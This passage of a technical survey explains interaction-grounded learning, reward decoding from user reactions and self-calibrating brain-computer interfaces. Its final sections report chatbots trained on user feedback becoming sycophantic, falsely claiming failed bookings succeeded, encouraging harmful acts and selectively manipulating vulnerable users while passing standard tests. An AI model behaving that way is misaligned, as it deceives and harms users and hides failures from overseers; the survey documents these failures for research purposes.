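Some of these may be states in which every action earns the same average reward, c. Each action then has a posterior of c/(K · c) = 1/K after a good reaction and also 1/K after a bad one. The posterior therefore contains no information about the reward, so the designer has to supply c.

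The agent can at least recognise these states, because the posterior is never flat in a state where the actions differ enough to satisfy the earlier conditions. In the example with ten actions, the best action's posterior is 0.4 after a good outcome and 0.025 after a bad one, compared with 0.1 for a flat posterior. In general, some action's posterior differs from 1/K by at least

κ = (K · θ − α) / (K · (K − α))

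which is 6/80 = 0.075 here. If the largest difference is below κ/2, the decoder returns c. If it is above κ, the decoder uses the ramp. In between it takes a weighted average of the two, so that small errors do not make the decoded reward jump.

The theory allows only one value of c for all such states and all users. If a booking assistant is stuck and nothing it says will help, the average reward would be near 0, but if it has done everything right and any polite closing remark will do, the average would be near 1. No single c fits both cases. The theory also excludes states in which the actions' rewards differ only slightly, such as 0.5 for one action and 0.45 for the other nine.

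To learn a policy, the agent uses its records to estimate how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. It adds one imaginary visit to each possible next state, so that it never rules one out too early. If an action led to the better of two states in 8 out of 10 cases, the estimated probability of that state is (8 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 0.75. For each new context, the agent then computes a policy that has a high predicted reward but gives every action some probability.

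### Why the regret grows faster

The regret bound grows as T^(3/4), where T is now the number of episodes. To cut the average regret per episode to a tenth, the agent needs 10,000 times as many episodes, compared with 1,000 times under a bound of T^(2/3).

Three costs produce this exponent. Suppose the agent wants n₀ reactions from each final state.

- Collecting them from a state that it reaches with probability ε takes n₀/ε episodes.
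- Ignoring the states it can hardly ever reach costs up to about T · ε.
- Decoding errors shrink as 1/√n₀, so over T episodes they cost about T/√n₀.

A smaller ε raises the first term of the regret bound and lowers the second. If n₀ is √T and ε is 1/T^(1/4), all three terms are T^(3/4). The bound also grows with the number of states, actions and steps. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a better bound is possible.

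### A synthetic test and a booking assistant

In the synthetic test of Zhang and colleagues, each episode had three steps and five actions. The agent started in a good state. One action kept it in a good state with probability 0.9, and the other four did so with probability 0.1. It could never leave a bad state. If the agent was still in a good state at the last step, the same action earned a reward with probability 0.9 and the others with probability 0.1. Always taking this action has a value of 0.9³ = 0.729, while random actions have a value of about 0.02. The feedback equalled the reward in 70% of the contexts and was reversed in the other 30%.

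The average reward approached 0.7 over 40,000 episodes of policy learning. An agent that treated the feedback as the reward and planned separately for the two kinds of context would have averaged only about 0.51, because it would have aimed for failure in the reversed contexts. The algorithm therefore decoded the reversal correctly. But the best action was the same in every context, so the test did not require different policies for different users. An agent that ignored the context and maximised the feedback could also have reached 0.729, because the feedback matched the reward most of the time.

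In the booking test, the agent chose a clarifying question and then one of five bookings. The average reward rose to 0.95. Picking a booking at random would be right a fifth of the time. The agent acted at random for the first 500 requests, fitted the posterior, and learned its policy on the other 3,200.

The regret bound does not cover this test. Zhang and colleagues skipped the step of learning how to reach each state, because the state was the whole conversation so far and there were far too many states. They also trained the policy with a standard method for language models instead of the planning algorithm in the proof. The agent's models were pre-trained language models, as in the chat experiment, and every wrong booking differed from the right one in some detail, such as the cuisine or the number of people. The policy model could therefore have rejected many wrong bookings just by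 comparing them with the request.

A language model also wrote the users' reactions. Its instructions, as printed in the appendix, included whether the user was satisfied but not the request or the booking. The reactions therefore depended only on the reward, and the test did not include users who express themselves differently.

### Do conversations fit the assumptions?

Zhang and colleagues present conversations with language models as a main use of their method. Three of its assumptions are questionable there.

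**The reward comes only at the end.** Zhang and colleagues argue that satisfaction depends mainly on the final answer. Someone who had to answer five unnecessary questions may still be annoyed even if the booking is right. The theory can allow for this if the final state includes the whole conversation, but then hardly any state occurs twice, so the agent cannot collect enough reactions in each. The method also ignores users' reactions along the way, such as rephrasing a question. Zhang and colleagues list these reactions as future work.

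**Actions have the same effects in every context.** This assumption is reasonable for a robot, which obeys the same physics whatever its task. But in a conversation, the next state includes the user's reply, which depends on who they are and what they want. The booking test violates the assumption because the simulated users answered the clarifying questions according to their original request. Handling effects that vary with the context is also listed as future work.

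**A perfect decoder exists.** It must be possible to recover the reward without error from every reaction, given the context and the final state. Suppose the user in the example with ten actions says "thanks" after every good outcome and, out of politeness, after a fifth of the bad ones. In 100 rounds of random actions there are 20 good outcomes and 80 bad ones, so the user says "thanks" 20 + 16 = 36 times. The agent takes the best action in 10 rounds, and on average 8.4 of these draw a "thanks". The posterior probability of the best action given a "thanks" is therefore 8.4/36 = 0.23, which is below the start of the ramp at 0.2625. The learner would never record a reward, and more data would not help. The designer could lower the start of the ramp, but would have to know how polite the user is.

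Silence is a harder case, because many users leave without a word whether or not they got what they wanted.

### Feedback that contains more than the reward

The ramp gives the wrong result for a complaint such as "I said four people, not two", but the complaint also shows the agent how to correct the booking. Interaction-grounded learning reduces each reaction to an estimate of the reward, so even a perfect decoder would discard this information. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) analyses a setting in which the agent can use it. The agent still never sees a reward, but it starts with a list of hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a text that describes the problem fully enough to determine the reward of every action. For a recommender, a hypothesis might be a description of the user's taste in films.

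Their analysis makes three assumptions:

1. The true hypothesis is on the list, and the agent can work out the rewards that each hypothesis implies.
2. The agent has a **verifier**, which takes an action, the feedback and a hypothesis, and returns 0 if they are consistent and a penalty of up to 1 if they are not.
3. On average, no other hypothesis gets a lower penalty than the true one, whatever the action.

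The verifier can rule out some hypotheses without identifying the true one. If the agent books a table for two and the user replies "more than that", the verifier rules out a party of two but not parties of four or six.

Xu and colleagues measure the difficulty of a problem by its **transfer eluder dimension**. This is roughly the largest number of actions the agent may have to try before the feedback determines the rewards of all the other actions. More precisely, it is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which, for each action, two hypotheses fit the feedback on all earlier actions but imply clearly different rewards for that action.

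The main example is a solution with L steps, each chosen from a fixed set of options, which earns a reward only if every step is right. The last column below gives the approximate dimension for four steps with ten options each, ignoring constant factors.

| Feedback | Dimension grows as | Four steps, ten options |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | options^L | 10,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | options × L | 40 |
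| The correction of the first wrong step | L | 4 |
| The whole correct solution | constant | 1 |

The first row contains only the reward, so it also applies to a learner that decodes the reward perfectly and ignores everything else. Xu and colleagues also prove that, in general, if the verifier can distinguish hypotheses whenever they imply different rewards, the problem is no harder by this measure than learning from the rewards themselves.

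Their algorithm, HELiX, removes hypotheses that fit the feedback too poorly. If one action is best under all remaining hypotheses, it takes that action. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest reward under any single remaining hypothesis. Its regret grows at most as T^(3/4) times the square root of the dimension, or as √T if the penalty is a squared error. Xu and colleagues point out that the dimension can overstate the difficulty. It can be infinite even for a trivial problem, in which the feedback identifies the best action but contains nothing about rewards.

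In practice, HELiX has a language model propose several hypotheses that fit the feedback so far, suggest an action for each, and score every action under every hypothesis. Xu and colleagues tested it on Battleship and Minesweeper with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is several generations old. HELiX collected more reward than the same model did when it acted immediately on a single hypothesis, with the clearest gain in Minesweeper. However, neither game has a user whose reactions the agent must learn to interpret. The method also depends on the model proposing plausible hypotheses and scoring actions fairly under each one, and Xu and colleagues say more research is needed on whether current models can do this.

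Xu and colleagues describe interaction-grounded learning as a special case of their setting. The protocol does fit, but that does not solve the mirror problem. Suppose each hypothesis includes both a reward function and a decoder, because the meaning of the reactions is unknown. For every hypothesis on the list, there may be another with both reversed that fits all possible feedback equally well. If so, no verifier can rule out either one, even though they imply opposite rewards. The dimension is then infinite, and the bound guarantees nothing. The designer has to exclude the reversed hypotheses in some other way, for example by assuming that random actions usually fail.

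A verifier that uses the ordinary meanings of words excludes them by treating "great" as praise. This works for users who mean what they say. But when the smart-speaker user says "great" sarcastically after a third failed attempt, such a verifier would penalise the true hypothesis, and HELiX could remove it permanently. A decoder that takes the context as input could learn what this user means, but it would need many of their reactions.

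## Finding the user's goal and the meaning of the signals together

The methods described so far rule out the mirror image of a user's wishes by assuming something about average rewards, for example that random actions usually fail. An older line of research instead assumes that the user's goal is on a finite list written by the designer, such as the 25 squares of a grid where a user might want to move a cursor. For each possible goal, the program works out which of its past actions would have been right and labels the user's recorded reactions accordingly. Only the true goal gives every reaction its true label. The program keeps the goal under which the labelled reactions are most consistent, and the labels then show what the reactions mean.

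Researchers call such an interface **self-calibrating**, because it collects labelled examples of the user's signals during ordinary use.

### Four digits and two blank buttons

*IFTT-PIN* (Grizou, 2022) demonstrates the idea with a way of entering a PIN. The screen colours half the digits yellow and half grey, and the user presses a button to indicate the colour of the digit they want. The colours then change, and after a few rounds only one digit fits all the answers. In the older method it builds on, one button is yellow and the other grey, but in IFTT-PIN the buttons are blank and the user decides privately which ones mean yellow.

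A small version has four digits and two buttons, one for each colour. The user wants to enter a 3 and has decided that the left button means yellow.

| Round | Button pressed | Colour of 0 | Colour of 1 | Colour of 2 | Colour of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | yellow | grey | grey | yellow |
| 2 | Right | yellow | yellow | grey | grey |
| 3 | Left | grey | grey | yellow | yellow |
| 4 | Left | grey | yellow | grey | yellow |

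Each of the last four columns gives a different set of labels for the same presses. If the user wanted a 0, both buttons would have meant yellow in the first two rounds, which rules out 0. A 2 is ruled out too, because both buttons would have meant grey. That leaves 3, if left means yellow, and 1, if left means grey. Round 3 can't separate them, because 1 and 3 have opposite colours again. In round 4, 1 and 3 are both yellow, and the user presses left. If the user wanted a 1, left would now mean yellow after meaning grey twice, so the digit must be 3.

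The interface can't distinguish two digits as long as their colours have always been the same or always opposite. Because it chooses the colours, it can always arrange a round that separates them.

The full version has ten digits and nine buttons. The user can divide the buttons between the two colours in 2⁹ − 2 = 510 ways. With coloured buttons, it takes three or four presses to enter a digit. With blank buttons it takes more, because the first press of any button fits every digit. A user who pressed a new button each time would reveal almost nothing in the first nine rounds.

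### From presses to brain signals

Unlike presses of a button, no two brain recordings are identical, so their consistency is a matter of degree. Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues (2014), in *Calibration-Free BCI Based Control*, studied a cursor on a grid of 25 squares. The user has a target square in mind and watches the cursor, which can move in four directions or signal that it has arrived. A wrong move elicits an error-related potential in the user's brain. In interaction-grounded learning terms, the cursor's position is the context, the move is the action and the brain recording is the feedback. The latent reward is 1 if the move was right for the target.

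For each of the 25 squares, the program sorts the recordings into those that would follow right moves and those that would follow wrong ones if that square were the target, then measures how much the two groups overlap. Suppose recordings average 1 after wrong moves and 0 after right ones, and a candidate target mislabels the same share of each group.

| Share mislabelled | Average of recordings labelled "wrong" | Average of recordings labelled "right" | Gap |
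|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (the true target) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 100% (a mirror image) | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Neighbouring squares share most of their labels, so their gaps are similar and the program needs many moves to tell them apart. When one target is far enough ahead of all the others, the program accepts it. It then labels all past recordings as this target implies, and the search for the next target starts with a trained decoder.

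The last row is the mirror problem again, since reversed labels separate the two groups just as well.

### Goals with opposite labels

In a corridor where the cursor can only move left or right, every move towards one end is a move away from the other. A user who wants the left end and one who wants the right end can therefore produce the same recordings with opposite meanings. Grizou and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell such goals apart, so they add a "stop" action that is correct only at the target. Stopping in the middle of the corridor is wrong for both users, so the system can learn from the user's reaction what disapproval looks like.

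*Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions* (Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues, 2014) gives a second example, a T-shaped path with a possible target at each end of the bar. Moves along the bar alone cannot reveal the user's goal because their labels are opposite under the two goals, and moves along the stem alone cannot reveal it because their labels are the same under both. But if the cursor makes both kinds of move, the user's signals on the stem show what approval looks like, and the signals on the bar then show which end the user wants.

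The program therefore has to plan its moves. In simulations with recorded brain signals, a program that always moved the cursor toward the most likely target never identified a target within 400 steps. Grizou and colleagues' planner favors moves for which the candidate goals predict different signals, either because the goals imply different labels for the move or because they imply different signals for the same label.

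The list of goals largely takes the place of the assumptions about average rewards used elsewhere. The grid has 25 positions and five actions, which gives 125 combinations and 2¹²⁵ ways to label the full set as right or wrong. Only 25 of these labelings correspond to a target on the list. A user who wants the cursor to avoid a square would have a listed goal with right and wrong swapped, but the designer left such goals off the list.

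### Steering a cursor without calibration

Work on this approach began a decade before the 2021 paper on interaction-grounded learning. According to *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions*, Lopes and colleagues built a system in 2011 that learned a task and the meaning of symbolic signals together, but it needed some signals with known meanings to begin with. In 2013, Grizou and colleagues removed that requirement with a robot that learned from spoken feedback.

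The first test with live brain signals had four participants, each with five randomly chosen targets. The cursor moved every three seconds. The program identified all 20 targets, taking between 47 and 157 moves for each. The average was 85 moves, or a little over four minutes. Grizou and colleagues say a normal calibration takes 300 to 600 labelled examples.

In *Exploiting Task Constraints for Self-Calibrated Brain-Machine Interface Control Using Error-Related Potentials*, Iturrate, Grizou and colleagues (2015) ran a longer test with eight participants. They used a more cautious algorithm because the earlier one could reach high confidence too soon. Each session had 500 moves and lasted about 50 minutes. The program took 165 moves on average to reach a first target and about 60 for each later one.

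To compare this with ordinary calibration, the researchers trained a decoder on labelled recordings from the same sessions and simulated using it on the rest.

| Average per person | Self-calibration, live | Labelled calibration, simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples | 0 | 202 |
| Moves until the first target, including calibration | 165 | 306 |
| Correct targets in 500 moves | 6.88 | 3.97 |
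| Wrong targets in 500 moves | 1.50 | 0.10 |

Self-calibration reached more correct targets, but 12 of its 67 targets (18%) were wrong, compared with about 2.5% in the simulation with labelled calibration. That error rate may be tolerable for controlling a cursor, but hardly for a wheelchair. The advantage in correct targets also shrinks in longer sessions, because the user has to calibrate only once.

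Results differed greatly between participants. One reached 16 correct targets and two wrong ones, while another reached two of each. Iturrate and colleagues suggest that some users would benefit from a few minutes of labelled calibration first.

More than 90% of the labels were correct for every participant, even those whose signals a decoder could classify with less than 60% accuracy. This is possible because the program labels each recording according to the target it has identified and does not have to interpret the recording in isolation. Many moves get the right label even when that target is wrong.

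The system used some prior knowledge about error signals. These signals have more power on average than signals after correct moves, so Iturrate and colleagues favoured goals under which the recordings labelled "wrong" were stronger. They also chose the measurement window and electrodes based on earlier research on error-related potentials. A system for an unfamiliar kind of signal would have neither advantage.

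Both cursor studies also assume that a recording depends only on whether the move was correct, which is the full conditional independence assumption of the 2021 paper. If participants' eyes follow the cursor and the electrodes pick up the eye movements, recordings after leftward moves will differ from those after rightward moves, whatever the participant thinks of the moves. If the target were at the left edge, all leftward moves would be correct and all rightward moves incorrect, so this hypothesis would separate the recordings well even if the participant wanted a different target. Iturrate and colleagues reduced this risk by telling participants not to move their eyes while the cursor moved.

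### A vault and a PIN pad

*The Open Vault Challenge* (Grizou, 2019) turned the approach into a public puzzle. Grizou opened a transparent vault containing a chocolate egg by entering a four-digit code on a touch screen with blank buttons, and people watching had to work out the code. In another version, the user could click anywhere on the screen instead of pressing buttons, so a place on the screen could mean yellow or grey. Students and staff at his institute tried to crack the vault over many days, but the paper reports no success rates.

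In *IFTT-PIN*, McConkey, Ayranci and colleagues (2024) measured how well people can use the blank buttons. Their 24 participants, aged 18 to 24, entered a PIN with an ordinary pad, with coloured buttons and with blank ones. They entered digits about 1.4 times as fast with coloured buttons as with blank ones. They were significantly faster 21 days after their first attempt, so people can remember how to use an interface whose buttons have no fixed meaning.

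The participants also watched videos of somebody entering PINs and tried to read the digits, with full control over the playback. Blank buttons made them about 8.5 times slower than coloured ones. Only two people decoded any digits in the five minutes originally planned, so the researchers gave seven of the participants an hour. This protects only against unaided observers, because a video that shows the colours and the presses contains everything the interface uses to infer the PIN, and a program could do the same.

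The PIN study shows that people can keep a private code in mind and apply it reliably. It is weaker evidence about reactions such as frowns, which people do not choose and may not use consistently.

### Known proportions in brain-controlled spelling

A related method learns what the signals mean without testing goals one by one. In a brain-controlled speller, the screen flashes groups of letters while the user concentrates on one letter. The brain responds more strongly to flashes that include this letter, so a decoder that can recognise the stronger response can identify the letter. Hübner, Verhoeven and colleagues (2017), in *Learning from Label Proportions in Brain-Computer Interfaces*, learn what this response looks like by controlling how often each letter flashes.

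They explain the principle with people's weights. A group of 50 men and 40 women weighs 6,600 kg in total, and a group of 40 men and 60 women weighs 7,100 kg. These totals give two equations with one solution, an average of 80 kg for men and 65 kg for women, which can be found without weighing anyone individually.

In the speller, the flashes come in two kinds of sequence. Whatever letter the user wants, it appears in 3 of the 8 flashes of a short sequence and in 2 of the 18 flashes of a long one. The average responses are therefore

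- short sequence: 3/8 · wanted + 5/8 · unwanted
- long sequence: 2/18 · wanted + 16/18 · unwanted

where "wanted" and "unwanted" stand for the average responses to flashes with and without the user's letter. Solving for the response to the wanted letter gives

wanted = 3.37 · short average − 2.37 · long average

Suppose the voltage at one electrode averages −8 microvolts after a wanted flash and 0 after an unwanted one. The short sequences then average −3 and the long ones −0.89. The formula recovers the wanted-flash average, 3.37 × (−3) − 2.37 × (−0.89) = −8, without any labels showing which individual flashes contained the letter.

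There is no mirror-image solution here, because swapping "wanted" and "unwanted" would require different proportions. The assumption that random guesses usually fail works in a similar way, but in this method the designer builds the proportions into the interface and does not have to guess them from what users are like.

The formula also increases noise because it multiplies the two averages by 3.37 and 2.37. If both have the same variance, the variance of the result is 3.37² + 2.37² ≈ 17 times as large. Sequences with more extreme proportions would reduce the noise, but they would need many more blank symbols on the screen.

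The method also relies on a form of conditional independence, which requires the response to a wanted letter to be the same on average in both kinds of sequence. The brightness of a flash affects the response, so Hübner and colleagues added blank symbols until every flash lit up 12 of the 42 positions. They also mixed the two kinds of sequence within each letter so that tiredness would affect both equally. One of 26 tests for a remaining difference was significant.

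Thirteen people each spelled a 63-character sentence three times, at about 25 seconds per character, and the decoder started from scratch each time. It chose the right character 84.5% of the time, compared with 3% for guessing, and 90.2% of the time after about the first seven characters. When the final decoder was applied to the whole sentence again, ten of the 13 participants had at most one error. This correction is useful for text, which the user can read later, but not for a robot arm, because movements it has already made can't be undone.

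Some of this success is due to clear signals. A decoder trained with labels ranked a wanted flash above an unwanted one 97.5% of the time. The participant with the weakest signals also did badly in the live test. An earlier label-free method by Kindermans and colleagues starts from random decoders and improves them step by step. Once it had all 63 characters, it did better than the method based on known proportions on most sentences, but early on it either worked very well or failed for a long time, depending on its starting values.

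### A face held in mind

A list of 25 squares or ten digits is short enough to test every entry. *Self-Calibrating BCIs* (Grizou, de la Torre-Ortiz and Ruotsalo, 2025) extended the approach to faces, which nobody can list in full. The study used a program that turns any set of 512 numbers into a picture of a face, with similar sets producing similar faces. The 29 participants memorised a face and then watched a stream of faces, one every half-second, while silently counting those that matched.

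The algorithm, CURSOR, gives a score to any candidate face in four steps:

1. Calculate the distance between the candidate and each face in the stream.
2. Train a model to predict these distances from the brain recordings, and measure its error.
3. Shuffle the recordings, so that they no longer belong to the right faces, and repeat step 2.
4. Divide the error with shuffled recordings by the error with the true ones.

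If the candidate is the memorised face, the recordings should help predict the distances, and the score should be above 1. The shuffling corrects for candidates that are far from everything in the stream. Their distances are all nearly equal, so a model can predict them well without any brain recordings.

CURSOR gave the memorised face an average rank of 6.6 among 60 candidates, compared with about 30 for random ranking. The top candidate was 2.9 units away from the memorised face, compared with 23 for a random choice. In a separate test with 53 people, viewers failed to identify the target in 38% of trials when the other face was 3.6 units away; guessing would fail in 50%. When CURSOR searched a simplified space of faces instead of ranking a fixed set, it came within 0.93 units on average, too close for people to see a difference.

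These results come from recorded data, which the researchers prepared in a way that made the task easier. The participants had memorised different faces. To get a large dataset for each target, the researchers kept the brain recordings but replaced each face in the stream with a new one that was as far from a common target as the original was from the memorised face. The recordings could then depend on the new faces only through that distance, so the data satisfied conditional independence by design. The analysis also pooled 9,234 recordings, about 318 per person, so it does not show that CURSOR could find a face from one person's session. The paper lists real-time use as untested.

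Results on recorded data can be a poor predictor of live performance. *Is User Calibration Still Necessary for Continuous Myoelectric Control?* (2026) compared nine controllers that use muscle signals to move a cursor. The three calibrated to the user were more accurate on recordings. The other six were trained on hundreds of other people, and users completed about as many live tasks with them and moved the cursor more directly.

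### What each approach has to assume

| | Candidate goals | Known proportions | Interaction-grounded learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the designer must know | A list that includes the user's goal, and the right actions for each goal | How often the wanted item appears in each sequence | A condition on average rewards, such as that random actions usually fail |
| What must stay the same | The reactions to right and to wrong actions | The average responses, in both kinds of sequence | The reaction to each reward, though some methods let it vary with the action or the context |
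| Main evidence | Live tests with 4 and 8 people steering a cursor, and 24 entering PINs | A live test with 13 people | Simulations and converted datasets, and one picture recommender with real users |

The cursor experiments were quick because the program only had to choose from a list of 25 goals, each a possible explanation of its data. Once it had found the target, it could label every move. The digit-image experiments in interaction-grounded learning took 60,000 rounds because the learner had to work out a policy for images as well as the meaning of the feedback.

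But for many applications nobody can write such a list. The designer of a picture recommender would have to describe every taste and say which pictures are right for each one. If the true goal is missing from the list, the cursor program can still become confident in a wrong one, because it only compares the listed goals with each other. The PIN pad would sometimes detect the problem, since every digit might turn out to be inconsistent.

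People must also judge each action as the program expects. *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*, a review of the field, points out that the cursor method assumes a user who always follows an optimal policy. This is easy in a corridor, but a grid often has several shortest routes, and a user with one in mind might perceive a move along another as an error. The four-person study allowed for a 10% rate of such misjudgements, but a user who consistently preferred one route would repeat the same "errors", which could favour a different target.

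The experimenters assigned the targets in the live experiments on goals, so they could count how often the program was wrong. The Windows recommender and the simulated brain scans don't provide a comparable error rate for people.

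## When the agent or the user changes the signal

The methods described so far assume that the way a given reward produces reactions stays the same in every round, which Xie and colleagues call a stationary environment. The derivation of their 2021 score treats the average decoded reactions to good and bad outcomes, m₁ and m₀, as constants. In practice, these averages can change because the signal drifts, the user adapts to the machine, or the agent finds actions that make people look pleased without satisfying them.

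### Drift

A tired user smiles less, and electrodes shift. Xie and colleagues note that brain signals also often change meaning over time. Maghakian and colleagues expect a slower drift in recommender systems, where a hand-tuned reward could become obsolete within a few years as users change how they communicate.

Suppose a user at first smiles after 80% of right guesses and 10% of wrong ones, and after an hour smiles half as often in both cases.

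| Smile rate | Action that is right 60% of the time | Action that is right 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | 52% | 31% |
| Second hour | 26% | 15.5% |

The better action draws more smiles in both hours. But a learner that tried the worse action mostly in the first hour and the better one mostly in the second would see smile rates of 31% for the worse action and 26% for the better one, and would choose the worse one. Random exploration avoids this mistake because it spreads both actions over both hours. Importance weighting also avoids it, as long as the learner uses the probability each action had at the time.

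Even then, a falling smile rate could mean either that the user is tired or that the guesses have got worse. A fresh user would also smile 26% of the time if the device were right in only 23% of rounds.

### Users who adapt

In neurofeedback, people watch a display of their own brain activity and learn to control it. Xie and colleagues point out that the person usually adapts to the algorithm in neurofeedback, whereas in interaction-grounded learning the algorithm adapts to the person. If both adapt at once, the learner's older data reflect a way of signalling that the user has since abandoned.

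People also use reactions to get what they want next. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two collections of real chatbot conversations and found that in both, prompts whose answers drew praise were slightly more toxic than random prompts. In one collection they were also of lower quality, and many came from users who praised the model to encourage it to break its safety rules. The small difference in toxicity is uncertain because the language model used to identify praise and complaints classified only 55% of messages correctly in a check on full conversations.

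Some of this praise may be sincere. If so, a decoder that interprets it as satisfaction is correct, though satisfying this user may harm somebody else. But praise meant to coax out the next answer carries little information about whether the last one satisfied the user.

### Smiles without satisfaction

Suppose a chatbot can give a useful answer or a flattering one, and people smile at the flattering one 90% of the time whether or not it satisfies them.

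| | Useful answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 60% | 30% |
| Smiles among satisfied users | 80% | 90% |
| Smiles among dissatisfied users | 20% | 90% |
| **Smiles among all users** | **56%** | **90%** |

The flattering answer satisfies half as many people as the useful one, but a decoder that treats smiles as reward scores it higher. If satisfied and unsatisfied people each smiled at flattery as often as they do at useful answers, 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38% would smile. Instead 90% do, and the extra 52 percentage points come from the flattery itself. The feedback therefore depends on the action even when the reward is known, which violates the assumptions of the 2021 method and of IGL-P and its successors.

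The guarantees then no longer apply. If the baseline policy picks one of the two answers at random, 73% of users smile and 45% are satisfied. A policy that always flatters scores 0.90 − 0.73 = 0.17. According to the theory, this score equals the policy's advantage over the baseline times Δψ, the difference between the decoder's averages for good and bad outcomes. The advantage in satisfaction is −0.15, so Δψ would have to be −1.13, which is impossible for a decoder that returns values between 0 and 1. More data would only make the estimate of 0.17 more precise.

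The smile rates do not reveal the violation either. Other users might smile 90% of the time when satisfied and 5% of the time when not. If useful answers satisfy 60% of them and flattering answers satisfy all of them, the smile rates are again 56% for useful answers and 90% for flattering ones. These users meet the assumption, and flattery is the better choice for them.

Unlike drift, this error grows as the agent learns. Sycophancy is the tendency to affirm a user's view even when it is wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training on human preferences increases sycophancy if sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the model's highly rated answers before that training.

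In the example, suppose 10% of the chatbot's answers are flattering at first. Flattering answers then make up 15% of the answers that draw a smile. If each round of training makes the chatbot imitate the answers that drew smiles, the odds of a flattering answer grow by a factor of 0.90/0.56 ≈ 1.6 per round.

| Rounds of training | Flattering answers | Users who smile | Users who are satisfied | Smiles that come from satisfied users |
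|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 59% | 57% | 77% |
| 5 | 54% | 74% | 44% | 49% |
| 10 | 93% | 88% | 32% | 33% |

The smile rate rises throughout, so the training looks successful. A designer who checked the decoder before training would have found that 77% of smiles came from satisfied users, but that figure holds only for the answers the chatbot gave then.

### Chatbots in use

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update three days after completing its release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.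 A shorter OpenAI post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The model's behaviour felt slightly off to some expert testers, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive user signals, a decision it later called wrong. The user test relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as the new reward, so its good result was not independent evidence that the reward worked.

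This account is weak evidence about the cause. OpenAI calls its assessment early, gives no measurements, and had also changed the model's memory and how recent its data was. If the clicks did contribute, the case shows that knowing what a signal conventionally means, as with a thumbs-up, does not solve the problem.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) randomly assigned users to a baseline chatbot or to one of two versions trained to attract "Love" reactions, one moderately and one aggressively. Each version received at least a million prompts. Users gave more Love reactions as the training put more weight on predicted Love reactions, but the aggressively trained version also began to end conversations unnecessarily.

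*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on improving chatbots in production, suggests a possible reason. Users typically click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when people say "thank you" and "have a good night", so a model that predicts these clicks may give farewells high scores. Users also often skip the button after a clarifying question and click it after the final answer, which makes the model score long answers above questions. The ratio of positive to negative clicks also differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the model can predict clicks from the type of use instead of the quality of the answer. The team therefore does not train its chatbots directly on the predictions and uses them only as an additional score for ranking candidate answers.

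### Users who can be misled

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when some users reward harmful answers. They trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on feedback from users simulated by other language models. Each round of training made answers with very positive feedback more likely and answers with very negative feedback less likely.

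In one task, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but its booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give negative feedback when the chatbot mentioned the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to talk users out of the trip, or to continue as if nothing had happened. In another task, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and gave good feedback if it encouraged them. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to encourage them.

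Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users reward such encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged only them, treating everybody else properly. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, it scored the same as before training. The average success rate over all users would hardly reveal the problem either, because it would fall by at most 2 percentage points even if every answer to this group were harmful. In personalised interaction-grounded learning, the policy is also given information about who the user is.

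The researchers designed simulated users to reward harm, so the experiment shows how such users affect training but not how common they are. Harmful behaviour also increased in larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters.

### Thanks for a failed attempt

People also thank an assistant for trying. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, had a small language model shop in a simulated store by day and train each night on the attempts that a decoder had accepted. The decoder received the customer's request and reaction but not the result. When the model trained on true outcomes instead, its score rose from about 13 out of 100 to about 62 after two weeks.

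Five runs used a decoder that often mistook polite thanks for approval. Two reached 55 and 57, while the other three fell to between 0 and 3 on the first day and never recovered. On the first night, each of those three had trained on one to three attempts that ended when a customer politely gave up, for example with "thank you so much for trying to help me!" The model then stopped buying anything, so nearly everything it trained on later was a failure too.

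A new version of the decoder abstained unless the reaction was a clear verdict. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups for success, down from 15.8% for the earlier version. The true error rate is probably higher than 1.0%, because Kongsilp built the new decoder after seeing the failures and included a nearly identical example in the guide for labelling its training data. With the new decoder, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, but by day 60 they had fallen to between 9 and 22. They had accepted only about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 when the true outcome was known, but Kongsilp does not settle what caused the decline.

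In a second test, simulated customers asked for changes to bookings and orders but could not see the database. Of the conversations that the decoder accepted, 80% had failed. The larger of two models completed 23% of test tasks at the start and 4% after 30 days. Training on true outcomes also lowered the rate, to 13%, so customers' misleading thanks may not be the only cause. With three runs per condition, the difference between 4% and 13% was not statistically significant.

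The decoder correctly inferred that these customers were satisfied, because they thought the task was done. That is the right answer if the latent reward is satisfaction at that moment. But if the reward is whether the flights were cancelled, no decoder can recover it from the reaction of a customer who does not know whether they were.

### Written replies

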